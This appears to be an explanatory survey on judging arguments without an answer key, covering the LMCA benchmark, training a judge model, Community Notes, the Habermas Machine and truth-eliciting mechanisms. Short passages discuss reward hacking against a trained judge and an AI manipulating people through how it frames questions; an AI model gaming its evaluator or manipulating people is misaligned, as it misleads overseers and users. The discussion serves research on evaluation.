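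A second measure compares the ratings directly. For a reasonably clear critique, it adds up the absolute differences between the model's and the expert's ratings, with these weights:

error = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

For the premise 1 critique, Opus 4's error is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, where the 0.10 comes from correctness. This measure detects when a model overrates everything, but it can also penalise a model merely for being calibrated to better critiques than those in the dataset, whose average overall rating is only a little above 0.3.

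### How closely the raters agree

Cooper and colleagues used the second measure to compare Cooper's first ratings with those of three other experts and of GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025.

| Expert | Critiques rated | Expert's difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
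| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The experts' ratings were closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were, but not by much. These four experts then rated another test set of 52 critiques, and two more people rated part of it. The raters worked without seeing each other's scores, then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. Their first ratings differed from the final group average by 0.081 to 0.127, depending on the rater, and their final ratings by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's ratings differed from the same average by 0.169. This comparison somewhat favors the experts, because the average includes their own final ratings.

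Most large disagreements arose because raters read the position or the critique differently, or expected different amounts of detail in a refutation. Discussion resolved nearly all of them, by the lenient standard that no two raters' scores were still more than 0.3 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

One of the three exceptions shows how a debate's conclusion can affect an argument's rating. The position was that poverty doesn't reduce freedom, because only active interference by other people can do so. The critique compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removes their legs at birth, and suggested it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Cooper rated the critique 0.35 overall, and the others rated it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The critique's force depends on whether the reader shares the intuition, and readers who share it are probably more likely to reject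 the position anyway.

The test set also produced direct evidence for the dataset's central idea. Raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct still largely agreed about how strong the critique was. But this evidence comes from a single critique. A proper test would record raters' own views on many questions and check whether those views predict their ratings.

### Model scores

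In 2025, GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Newer and larger models generally did better, but letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where answers can be checked, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the LMCA score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Even a perfect judge would not reach 100, because the experts' ratings are noisy. The LMCA team uses the agreement between raters to estimate a ceiling of about 85.

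LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Another 20% comes from a decision theory test with 407 multiple-choice questions, and the last 20% from ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. A model that scored 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two would get 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6 (± 2.1). Given the weights, its LMCA score must have been at least 56, the score it would have if it got 100 on both other tests.

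The best LMCA scores were well below the ceiling, but Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach it in about a year. Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the decision theory questions correctly, so those questions leave little room to measure further improvement.

### Training a judge on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a report from the LMCA project, tested whether the ratings can also improve a model. The researchers asked the open model Qwen 3.6-27B for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no written reasoning, and averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Training moved these probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so small errors were penalised less than large ones. Training only the average would have been simpler, but the model could have learned to express a midpoint rating of 0.5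 by splitting its probability between the two ends of the scale.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested Qwen on five different splits of the data into training and test sets, and the trained model beat the original on each. Training closed about half of the gap in ranking error between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. On one split, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data, and to 0.053 after twelve.

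Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set contained 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The untrained model gave them an average of 0.72 and rated 29% of them 0.9 or higher. It also overrated equally bad critiques written by people, but rated only 10% of those 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none of the bad critiques in either group that high.

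The untrained model may have treated fluent, confident writing as good argument. Another possible explanation is that LMCA contains unusually many bad critiques that look good to a model, because the team used models to select some of the model-written critiques, favouring those that good judges disagreed about or rated highly.

To check whether training had only taught Qwen to recognise a writing style, the researchers reworded the critiques. The trained model kept its advantage, and its ratings barely changed. Results were mixed when the critiques were translated into Mandarin, with the trained model doing worse than the untrained one on two of the five divisions. Longer training widened the trained model's lead in Mandarin on one division, the only one where the researchers tried it. The rewording test rules out simple memorisation of phrases. However, rewording also barely changed the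 untrained model's ratings, so exact wording probably didn't cause its mistakes. The trained model could still be relying on a shallow cue that survives rewording, such as how generic an objection is.

The next step would be to reward a model for writing arguments that this judge rates highly, and the researchers expect reward hacking to be a major problem. The test results can't rule it out, because finding no badly overrated critiques among 58 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. If the judge badly overrated just 1% of bad critiques, a search through 100 of them would find at least one about 63% of the time, and reinforcement learning searches through far more than 100.

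### Whose judgement the ratings record

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so a model's score on LMCA mainly measures agreement with her. The checks on her ratings come from people with a similar background. The four experts who rated the whole test set all belong to the LMCA team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

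The estimated ceiling doesn't distinguish agreement about quality from a taste the raters share. Under the usual assumptions, a ceiling of 0.85 means that two independent sets of ratings correlate at about 0.85² = 0.72. Suppose that half of this agreement comes from the quality of the arguments and half from a shared liking for, say, the style of analytic philosophy. The better judge, which responds only to quality, would then score 60 on LMCA, while a judge that had also learned the raters' taste would score 85. There is no evidence that the shared taste is that large, but ratings from a single team can't show that it's small.

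Long discussions can also produce agreement through persuasion or fatigue. The team tried to prevent this by telling raters not to change a score just because others disagreed, and by keeping every original rating. Rechecking ratings without discussion also seems to have increased agreement. Before the meetings, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings in the test set, and her average difference from the eventual group average fell from 0.123 to 0.077.

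Cooper could see the best models' ratings during that check. Elsewhere in the dataset, she also re-examined the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest models. This could favour the models, because she may correct errors that they don't share, while the errors they do share never prompt a recheck. The team thought that seeing the models' ratings had little effect beyond that of rechecking alone.

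Raters weren't told who had written a critique, but they could often tell when it was written by a model. They had also written some of the longer critiques themselves, and these almost always received high ratings. A model could therefore do fairly well on LMCA by guessing who wrote each critique.

### Judging reasoning when the answer is known

Nobody can compare LMCA's ratings with the truth about free will, but researchers can test whether experts recognise good reasoning on problems with known solutions. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) collected 279 written explanations from teams of volunteers who had worked on logic puzzles, probability problems and similar tasks. Raters read two explanations for the same problem and picked the better justified one. Crowdworkers chose the explanation with the more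 accurate answer 62.2% of the time, and six experts who had taught logic did so 74.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The experts rated explanations for only nine of the problems, and on those nine they scored 76% and the crowdworkers 66%, by a slightly different calculation.

Pairs of experts agreed with each other 81% of the time, more often than they were right. If they agreed at the same rate when one explanation was more accurate than the other, both experts would have picked the worse explanation in about 16% of those cases. When two experts agreed, they would have been right about 80% of the time, only about six percentage points more often than a single expert.

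The experts did worst on a problem for which only about 7% of the teams' answers were correct. They chose the explanation with the more accurate answer 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Teams had to estimate the probability that a person drawn at random from two equal groups belongs to group A, given that the person has no flying licence. In group A 20% of people have a licence, and in group B 60% do. If each group has 100 people, 80 in A and 40 in B have no licence, so the answer is 80/120, or 67%. One team set out Bayes' theorem in formal notation but used the figures for people who do have a licence, and got 25%.

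Marcoci and colleagues suggest that the shortage of good answers made it harder to tell better reasoning from worse. The same may be true of contested philosophical questions. The raters in this study could also have solved the problems themselves before judging, which nobody can do for free will. The experts' 74% is therefore probably too high an estimate of how well experts recognise the better argument in philosophy. However, LMCA's raters spend far longer on each argument than the experts in this study, whose median choice took about 14 seconds.

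A newer study shows why it's important to have more than one rater. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) had 12 open models choose between pairs of arguments on 20 debate topics, and compared their 13,952 choices with those of crowdworkers. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, matched the human label 53% of the time. Choosing randomly among "A", "B" and "tie" matched 36% of the time, and always answering "A" matched 47%. But only one crowdworker judged each pair, so no one knows how often a second person would have agreed. The 53% could reflect poor models, careless labels or real differences of opinion. LMCA's repeated ratings at least allow an estimate of how well a model could do.

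The same study reports a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.493 for the Llama model. It reports 0.286 for random choices, which would score about 0 under the usual formula, so the plain percentages are a safer guide.

### Training an AI to convince philosophers

An obvious way to improve an AI's philosophy is to have it write arguments and reward those that philosophers rate highly. Critics object that this could hide incompetence. Suppose that a competent model writes a convincing argument 80% of the time and an incompetent one 10% of the time. If you start out 50% confident that a model is competent, seeing it write one convincing argument raises your confidence to 89%. If developers then train both models to be convincing and the rates rise to 95% and 90%, the same observation raises your confidence only to 51%, so a convincing argument is almost no evidence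 of competence.

The history of philosophy gives this objection some support. Traditions with different starting points have arrived at incompatible views, each plausible to its own adherents. An AI trained to be plausible to one group of philosophers might reproduce that group's errors. The critics would rather make an AI competent by some other means and use expert judgement only to catch mistakes, but nobody has a clear alternative. Training a model to imitate human philosophers, or to give consistent answers, also relies on what people find plausible.

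A partial remedy is to keep some expert ratings out of training and use them only for testing. LMCA could be used this way, since its owners restrict access to the data. But the test would be weaker if the judge were trained on similar ratings by the same experts, because a model that exploited those experts' blind spots would score well both with the judge and on the test.

The objection assumes that there is a philosophical truth for the AI to miss. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, doubts that there always is one. He sees much of philosophy as working out how to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. His example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to that case, but people may still care that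 an AI extends them the way they would. He therefore wants AIs to do "human-like philosophy", the kind that humans would endorse on reflection.

If Carlsmith is right, human judgement is part of what makes some philosophical answers good, and expert ratings come closer to measuring the quality of those answers. The ratings are still imperfect because a rater's view after ten minutes may differ from her view after long reflection. Different people might also reach different answers after reflection. Carlsmith accepts this and compares it to the familiar question of whose values an AI should follow.

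Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to become capable of human-like philosophy by default, but he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. LMCA measures how well a model can judge arguments when asked, so a high score doesn't show that the model will use the same judgement when it writes its own arguments.

His main example of a question that AIs will have to answer well is what counts as manipulation. A very capable AI might foresee that people will give opposite answers to a question depending on how it presents the question. Asking them which presentation was fair would not settle the matter, because their approval would depend on which one the AI chose.

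## Agreement between people who usually disagree

A writer can win one group's approval by repeating what the group already believes. This is harder when the judges disagree with each other, because a remark that pleases one side tends to annoy the other. If supporters and opponents of gun control both call an explanation of a gun law helpful, they are probably responding to something they both value, such as accuracy or clear sources, so their shared approval is better evidence of quality than ordinary approval votes.

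Informed discussion can have a similar effect. Someone who has heard only one side may approve of an answer because she doesn't know what it leaves out. Once she has read a balanced briefing and talked to opponents, she is more likely to notice the omission.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes is the system that X, formerly Twitter, uses to add corrections to misleading posts. Twitter launched it in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes about posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by Twitter staff, describe a model that predicts the rating that rater u will give to note n:

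r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the overall mean, or how favourable ratings are in general.
- iᵤ is the rater intercept, or how lenient this rater is.
- iₙ is the note intercept, or how helpful raters find this note beyond what the other terms explain.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoint factors, which place the rater and the note on a common scale. Their product is positive if both are on the same side, and negative if they are on opposite sides.

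The model finds the values that best fit the ratings, without labels marking raters as left-wing or right-wing. The scale therefore follows whatever divides the raters most.

The note intercept is the score because the other terms account for approval from lenient raters or from raters who share the note's viewpoint. A note counts as helpful, and X can display it, if its intercept is at least 0.40. It counts as not helpful if its intercept is −0.08 or below, and it needs more ratings if its intercept is in between. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same cut-offs.

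As a simplified example, suppose the raters form two equally lenient camps, with the left at +1 on the viewpoint scale and the right at −1, and that μ is 0.40. The average rating is then μ + iₙ + fₙ on the left and μ + iₙ − fₙ on the right. Averaging the two removes fₙ:

iₙ = (left average + right average) / 2 − μ

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who find it helpful | 90 of 90 | 42 of 50 |
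| Right-wing raters who find it helpful | 2 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| All raters who find it helpful | 92% | 82% |
| Note intercept | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Note viewpoint factor | +0.40 | +0.02 |

An early version of Birdwatch required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". It would have shown note A and rejected note B, while the newer model does the opposite. Note A reached 92% mostly because nine-tenths of its raters came from one camp.

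If only the 90 left-wing raters had seen note A, their ratings couldn't show whether it was good or merely agreeable to the left. Any intercept iₙ and viewpoint factor fₙ that add up to 0.60 would fit. Twitter's model chooses between them by penalising large values, with a weight of 0.15 on squared intercepts and 0.03 on squared viewpoint factors. The penalty is smallest when iₙ = 0.10 and fₙ = 0.50, so the note stays far below the cut-off even if everyone in one camp praises it.

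### The accuracy of displayed notes

Wojcik and colleagues tested the model by showing Twitter users misleading posts with or without notes. In December 2021, notes chosen by the new method made people 41% less likely to agree with a post's claim, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Twitter used this survey to select its algorithm, so luck may have inflated the selected algorithm's result. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction in agreement was 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

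These results measure opinion change, which a persuasive but false note could also have produced. Checking accuracy requires an outside judge. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* describes a study of 205 randomly sampled notes on COVID-19 vaccines, whose reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist. According to UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*, 97.5% of the notes were entirely accurate. The notes dated from December 2022 to December 2023. Vaccine safety is a favourable subject for accuracy because note writers can draw on a large body of medical research.

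*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) provides more recent but weaker evidence. Wack and Warren collected posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify in January and February 2026. Of the posts that Grok judged false, 7.0% displayed a note, compared with 1.6% of those it judged true. Grok gave the two verdicts about equally often, so about four in five of these notes were on posts it judged false. Some of the other notes may have corrected false posts that Grok had judged true, or added context to true but misleading ones. In an earlier study that Wack and Warren cite, Grok's verdicts matched a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time.

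X's rules also prevent it from displaying notes that confirm a true post, however widely raters agree with them. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in this dataset.

### Useful notes that never appear

Most notes never reach the public. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a display rate of 8.3% up to January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that from September 2025 to March 2026, X displayed 8.9% of notes written by people and 18.0% of those written by AI accounts. Many of the hidden notes may have been bad, but the vast majority of notes never received enough ratings for a decision, so being hidden doesn't show that the camps disagreed about them.

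A few studies have tried to count the useful notes among those that X never displays. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 74% of accurate notes correcting election misinformation did not get enough agreement to be displayed. Truong and colleagues simulated raters and notes, setting each note's true helpfulness themselves so they could check the algorithm's decisions. The algorithm hid only 1.3% of the helpful notes when every rater rated every note, but over 40% when ratings were as sparse as they are on X. It hid that many under every set of assumptions they tried, even though all the raters were honest. The simulations also differed in other ways, but scarce ratings probably explain much of the increase.

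Many false posts about elections still go without a note. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, looked at 189 posts that made false claims about the 2026 US midterms and found that only 13 had a note. One of those 13 posts claimed that 30 people in San Diego had illegally registered to vote at mailbox addresses in a UPS store, and the note explained that the addresses belonged to homes in the same development. NewsGuard's figure doesn't show how many of the other 176 posts had a good note waiting for approval.

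Mündges (2026) objects in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation* that requiring agreement lets partisans block facts that hurt their side. He was presenting the recommendations of a fact-checkers' network, which has an interest in the matter, but the objection is sound for checkable claims. If a database can show where 30 voters live, there's little reason to wait for both parties to approve the answer. Twitter's designers accepted this drawback because they cared more about keeping bad notes off the site than about displaying every good one.

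### Rewarding raters for agreement

The scoring model assumes that raters report their own opinions, but in September 2022 Twitter introduced a score that gave them a reason not to. The score rises when a person's ratings match the final decision on a note and falls when they don't, and people need a high enough score to write notes.

*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after 1 October 2022. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between how a person rated a note and how closely their viewpoint matched the note's fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

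The researchers interpret this as strategic conformity. Twitter also revised its rating form on 3 October 2022, and Elon Musk bought the company later that month, so the new score may not explain the whole change. But people who had been rating before October shifted more than newcomers, which fits the researchers' explanation. If they are right, some of the agreement between camps comes from conformity, and the note intercept overstates how many people independently found a note helpful.

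### The Habermas Machine

Community Notes looks for agreement about texts that volunteers have already written. The Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind, writes new texts that people with different views might all endorse. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people reach mutual understanding through communication. The main experiment appears in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure for a small group discussing a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

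1. Each member writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. A language model uses these opinions to write a number of candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, judging from that member's written opinion.
4. The system runs a simulated election on the predicted rankings and returns the top statements.
5. The members rank these themselves and write critiques of the winner.
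6. The system writes and ranks revised statements in the same way, using the critiques.
7. The members rank the revisions, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

This takes about 15 minutes per question. The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements by majority vote. A statement that beats all the others wins. If the majorities form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the method favours the statements with the strongest chains of victories. The researchers removed parts of the system in turn and found that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement.

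The experiments involved 5,734 participants. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that people preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's in 56% of cases. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The margin is modest, and the developers had trained the ranking model on participants' rankings, so the machine was optimised for the kind of approval the study measured. The machine took seconds to produce a statement, while human mediators took several minutes.

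Groups were also less divided after using the machine, while groups whose members only shared their opinions were not. The researchers repeated the experiment with a sample that reflected the UK population, and on some topics separate groups moved in the same direction. Compromise within each group would not usually produce this pattern, because about as many groups would move left as right. The shared movement could be due to good arguments or to a slant in the machine's writing.

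*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine doesn't inform its users and relies on them already knowing the subject. A group can therefore agree on a statement about the voting age without anyone in it knowing how 16-year-olds vote in countries where they can.

### Deliberative polling

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling decades before language models. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing material. The participants then meet for a day or more, discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts from opposing sides, and answer the original survey again. Fishkin takes these final answers to show what the public would think if it had a good chance to consider the issues. Participants don't have to reach a consensus, so they have less reason to hide disagreement.

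In September 2019, more than 500 registered American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues at an event called America in One Room. They answered the same questions before and after the event, as did a control group that did not attend. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin and colleagues reported that Democrats and Republicans who attended moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and felt more warmly towards the other party.

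Comparison with a control group can't separate the effects of the briefing, the experts and being among other voters, and a biased briefing could move opinions too. Organisers try to prevent bias by having people from different sides check the material. They often ask factual questions as well, which have known correct answers. Better scores show that participants learned something, but don't by themselves show that their new opinion about immigration policy is better than the old one.

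### Bland statements

Vague statements give people less to disagree with. "The minimum wage should be fair to workers and employers" might please everyone without settling whether the wage should be $10 or $20. A system that searches for agreement could learn to produce such statements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a related criticism by Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with genuine deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't want to steer discussion towards consensus.

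*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this can happen. Agora is a teaching tool in which students write a policy and see its predicted support. A language model uses interviews with 90 Americans to predict how each of them would react. Forty-four university students wrote policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should favour domestic applicants. The researchers asked every student to maximise predicted support and offered a $50 bonus for the policies that won the most. One group could hear interviewees explain their views, while the control group saw only how support was distributed.

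Both groups raised predicted support from about 50% to 70–75%. One control student described making a statement "as neutral as possible" by adding words that hid its meaning. Ravi and colleagues therefore also scored the content of each statement with a rubric:

Q = V × (S/3 + J/2 + P) / 3

V is 1 for a valid policy statement and 0 for an irrelevant one or an attempt to trick the system. S is specificity, from 0 for no clear stance to 3 for several connected details. J is justification, from 0 to 2. P is 1 if the statement acknowledges other perspectives. None of these scores depends on how many people agree.

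For example, the vague sentence about fairness might get S = 0, J = 0 and, generously, P = 1, for a score of 0.33. A more specific policy might raise the wage to $15 over four years, give small firms two extra years because of their thin margins, and mention workers who can't cover their rent. It might get S = 3, J = 1 and P = 1, for a score of 0.83, but the vague sentence could still win more support.

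Students who heard the interviews averaged 0.46 and the control group 0.35, although this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). About four-fifths of the gap came from acknowledging other perspectives, which is unsurprising because only one group had heard people explain theirs. Scores for specificity and justification barely differed. A language model did the scoring, after the researchers compared its scores with those of two people on 12 statements. The rubric doesn't measure whether a policy would work, so a detailed, well-argued case for a policy that would fail could score 1.

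The result shows that two sets of statements can get similar support and differ in other respects, though it doesn't prove that agreement makes statements bland. A developer could reasonably use a rubric like this to reject empty statements before looking for agreement among the rest.

### Outvoted minorities

A statement can win a vote if most of a group likes it, even if the rest do not. Suppose five people rate two statements from 0 to 100.

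| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three majority members | 90, 90, 90 | 70, 70, 70 |
| Two minority members | 20, 10 | 65, 60 |
| Members who prefer it | 3 | 2 |
| Average rating | 60 | 67 |
| Lowest rating | 10 | 60 |

The Schulze method uses only rankings and ignores how strongly people feel, so it would choose statement 1. Choosing the statement with the highest average rating, or the one whose lowest rating is highest, would select statement 2. But Tessler and colleagues note that these methods depend on one person's rating of 20 meaning the same as another's, and that they may reward people for exaggerating.

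In practice, the Habermas Machine gave minority opinions more weight than the example suggests. Its first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to how many people held them, and its revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than that. The critiques may have helped by letting people say what the first statement had left out.

Community Notes protects a minority more directly, because a note needs support from both sides even if one side has few raters. The same rule also lets a minority block notes. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the system broke down completely when about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they considered helpful.

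It also protects only minorities that differ from the majority along the model's single scale. If that scale runs from left to right, people at both ends could approve a note that misdescribes a small religious group. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fits a version of the model with two scales, which could pick up a second kind of disagreement. Wojcik and colleagues had tried this on the early data, and it improved predictions only slightly. A second division therefore explained little of the voting overall, but it could still matter a great deal to a small group.

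### Errors that both camps share

Balancing left and right doesn't remove an error they share. If both sides trust a confident tone, the model counts the extra approval as helpfulness.

An outside check can reveal such errors in factual claims, as the medical review of vaccine notes could have done. Raters also seem to value outside sources. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found links to fact-checkers in 7% of the English notes rated helpful and 1% of those rated not helpful.

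Linking to a fact-checker can't settle a question of value, so the best available remedy is probably to include people whose lives and assumptions differ from those of both camps. In 1800, most British Whigs and Tories would have agreed that women shouldn't vote. Asking women might have exposed a problem that balancing one party against the other could not.

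## Scoring answers without an answer key

A vote gives the same weight to someone who knows the answer and someone who is guessing. If most people make the same wrong guess, the majority will be wrong, even if the political camps are well balanced. Researchers have therefore looked for information that a vote count leaves out, such as what people expect others to say, or whether a model's answers contradict one another. The methods in this section can score answers without an answer key, although researchers have mostly tested them on questions that have one.

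### The surprisingly popular answer

Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because it is a large and famous city. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this usually also know that many others will get it wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, turn this into a rule. They ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will say yes. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted:

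choose "yes" if the actual share of yes votes > the average predicted share, and "no" if it is smaller

They illustrate the rule with a simple model. If Philadelphia were the capital, 20 out of 21 people (95%) would say yes. It isn't, but two out of three (67%) say yes anyway. People know both of these percentages but not which situation they are in. Before searching their memories, they all put the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 7/12. A person whose memory suggests "yes" raises this to 2/3, using Bayes' theorem, so she expects the share of yes votes to be

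2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 67% = 86%

A person whose memory suggests "no" is more confident (5/6) and expects 71% of people to vote "yes". The average prediction is that 81% will vote "yes", but only 67% do. "No" gets 33% of the votes, more than the predicted 19%, so the rule selects it.

The table compares this with a second model question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. It is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
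|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have the same votes and confidence levels but different predictions, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right.

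The rule works here because the right answer gets more votes when it is right than it would if it were wrong. Anyone who is unsure averages the two possibilities, and so predicts too few votes for the right answer. Prelec and colleagues prove that this holds for any yes-or-no question if:

- people start with the same background beliefs, and know how many would vote each way if the answer were yes and if it were no;
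- each person's private evidence is independent of everyone else's, given the true answer;
- people update by Bayes' theorem and vote for an answer when the evidence makes it probable enough;
- there are very many voters, and not all of them are right.

Real people don't meet these conditions exactly, but some departures do little harm. For example, people who guess 50% because they find the prediction too hard only pull the result towards the majority's answer.

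### Tests on questions with known answers

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, the diagnosis of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items for which people also stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting, 24.2% fewer than votes weighted by confidence, and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, though the last difference was not statistically significant.

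In the art questions, the majority could be less accurate than the average panel member. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional allowed for the fact that expensive works are rare, so the vote counted this shared knowledge once per voter. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this repetition by accepting a high valuation when about a quarter of the panel supported it.

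These gains probably overstate what the rule would add on ordinary questions. Every state-capital item named the state's largest city, which is easy to mistake for the capital, as with Philadelphia, and errors on those items fell by 48%. For the general knowledge test, the researchers chose questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half. Even so, errors fell by only 14%, partly because most of the average predictions were close to an even split, so the rule had few chances to overturn the majority.

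Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule for artistic merit, legal and historical disputes, and policies that nobody tried. It could detect that a minority knows something the majority has missed, for example if a few historians have read a letter that undermines the standard account. But it can't supply evidence that nobody has, so asking physicists in 1880 to vote and predict one another's votes would not have shown them that they were wrong to believe in the luminiferous aether.

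The rule's meaning is less clear for moral questions. Applied to utilitarianism, it assumes people know how many would accept the view if it were true and how many would if it were false, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that. A surprisingly popular moral view might just be one that people hold but rarely admit. The art study came close to testing the rule on questions of taste, since it also asked people whether they liked each work and how many others would, but the paper doesn't use those responses.

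The rule can also fail when nearly everyone is right. Suppose 92% of people say the Earth goes round the Sun, but the average prediction is 95%. The rule would then choose the other answer, treating the 8% as people with special knowledge.

Dishonest predictions can also reverse the result. In the Columbia example, about 43% of respondents would have to predict that everyone will say yes, but in the Philadelphia example, only about 18% would have to predict that nobody will say yes.

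### The Bayesian truth serum

The surprisingly popular rule grew out of the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in *Science* in 2004. It asks for the same two things, an answer and a prediction, but scores each person instead of choosing an answer. If you give answer j, your score is

ln(xⱼ / ȳⱼ) + Σₖ xₖ ln(yₖ / xₖ)

where xₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, yₖ is the share you predicted, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first term rewards you for an answer that is more common than people predicted. The sum is zero if your prediction was perfect and negative otherwise, which discourages the dishonest predictions described above.

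In the Philadelphia example, an honest no voter scores 0.61 and an honest yes voter scores −0.31. A yes voter can't know these scores in advance, so they give her no reason to switch. She thinks Philadelphia probably is the capital, in which case "no" would be surprisingly rare. By her estimate, the first term will average 0.01 if she says yes and −0.55 if she says no. A no voter expects 0.32 for "no" and −0.14 for "yes". Each does best by answering honestly, provided the others do too.

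The truth serum therefore rewards sincere answers, which can still be wrong. Rewarding sincerity makes it useful for questions of taste, where a researcher may only want to know a reader's honest preference. It could also discourage the conformity that may have affected Community Notes, because a rater would no longer gain simply by matching the majority.

A coalition can exploit the scoring formula. If five people in a hundred agree to give an answer that everyone else expects from one person in a thousand, each of them scores about ln(0.05/0.001) = 3.9 on the first term, far more than an honest answer did in the example above. Ordinary respondents also have to trust that honesty will raise their score, since few could work that out from the formula. Lehmann (2024) reviews the many similar mechanisms that economists have proposed since and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier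 to test and apply.

### Peer prediction with language models

Peer prediction, which dates from 2005, doesn't ask anyone to predict the votes. It rewards an answer for making other people's answers easier to predict. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, the predictor, estimates how probable one model's answer is before and after reading another's:

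score of answer A = ln P(answer B | answer A) − ln P(answer B)

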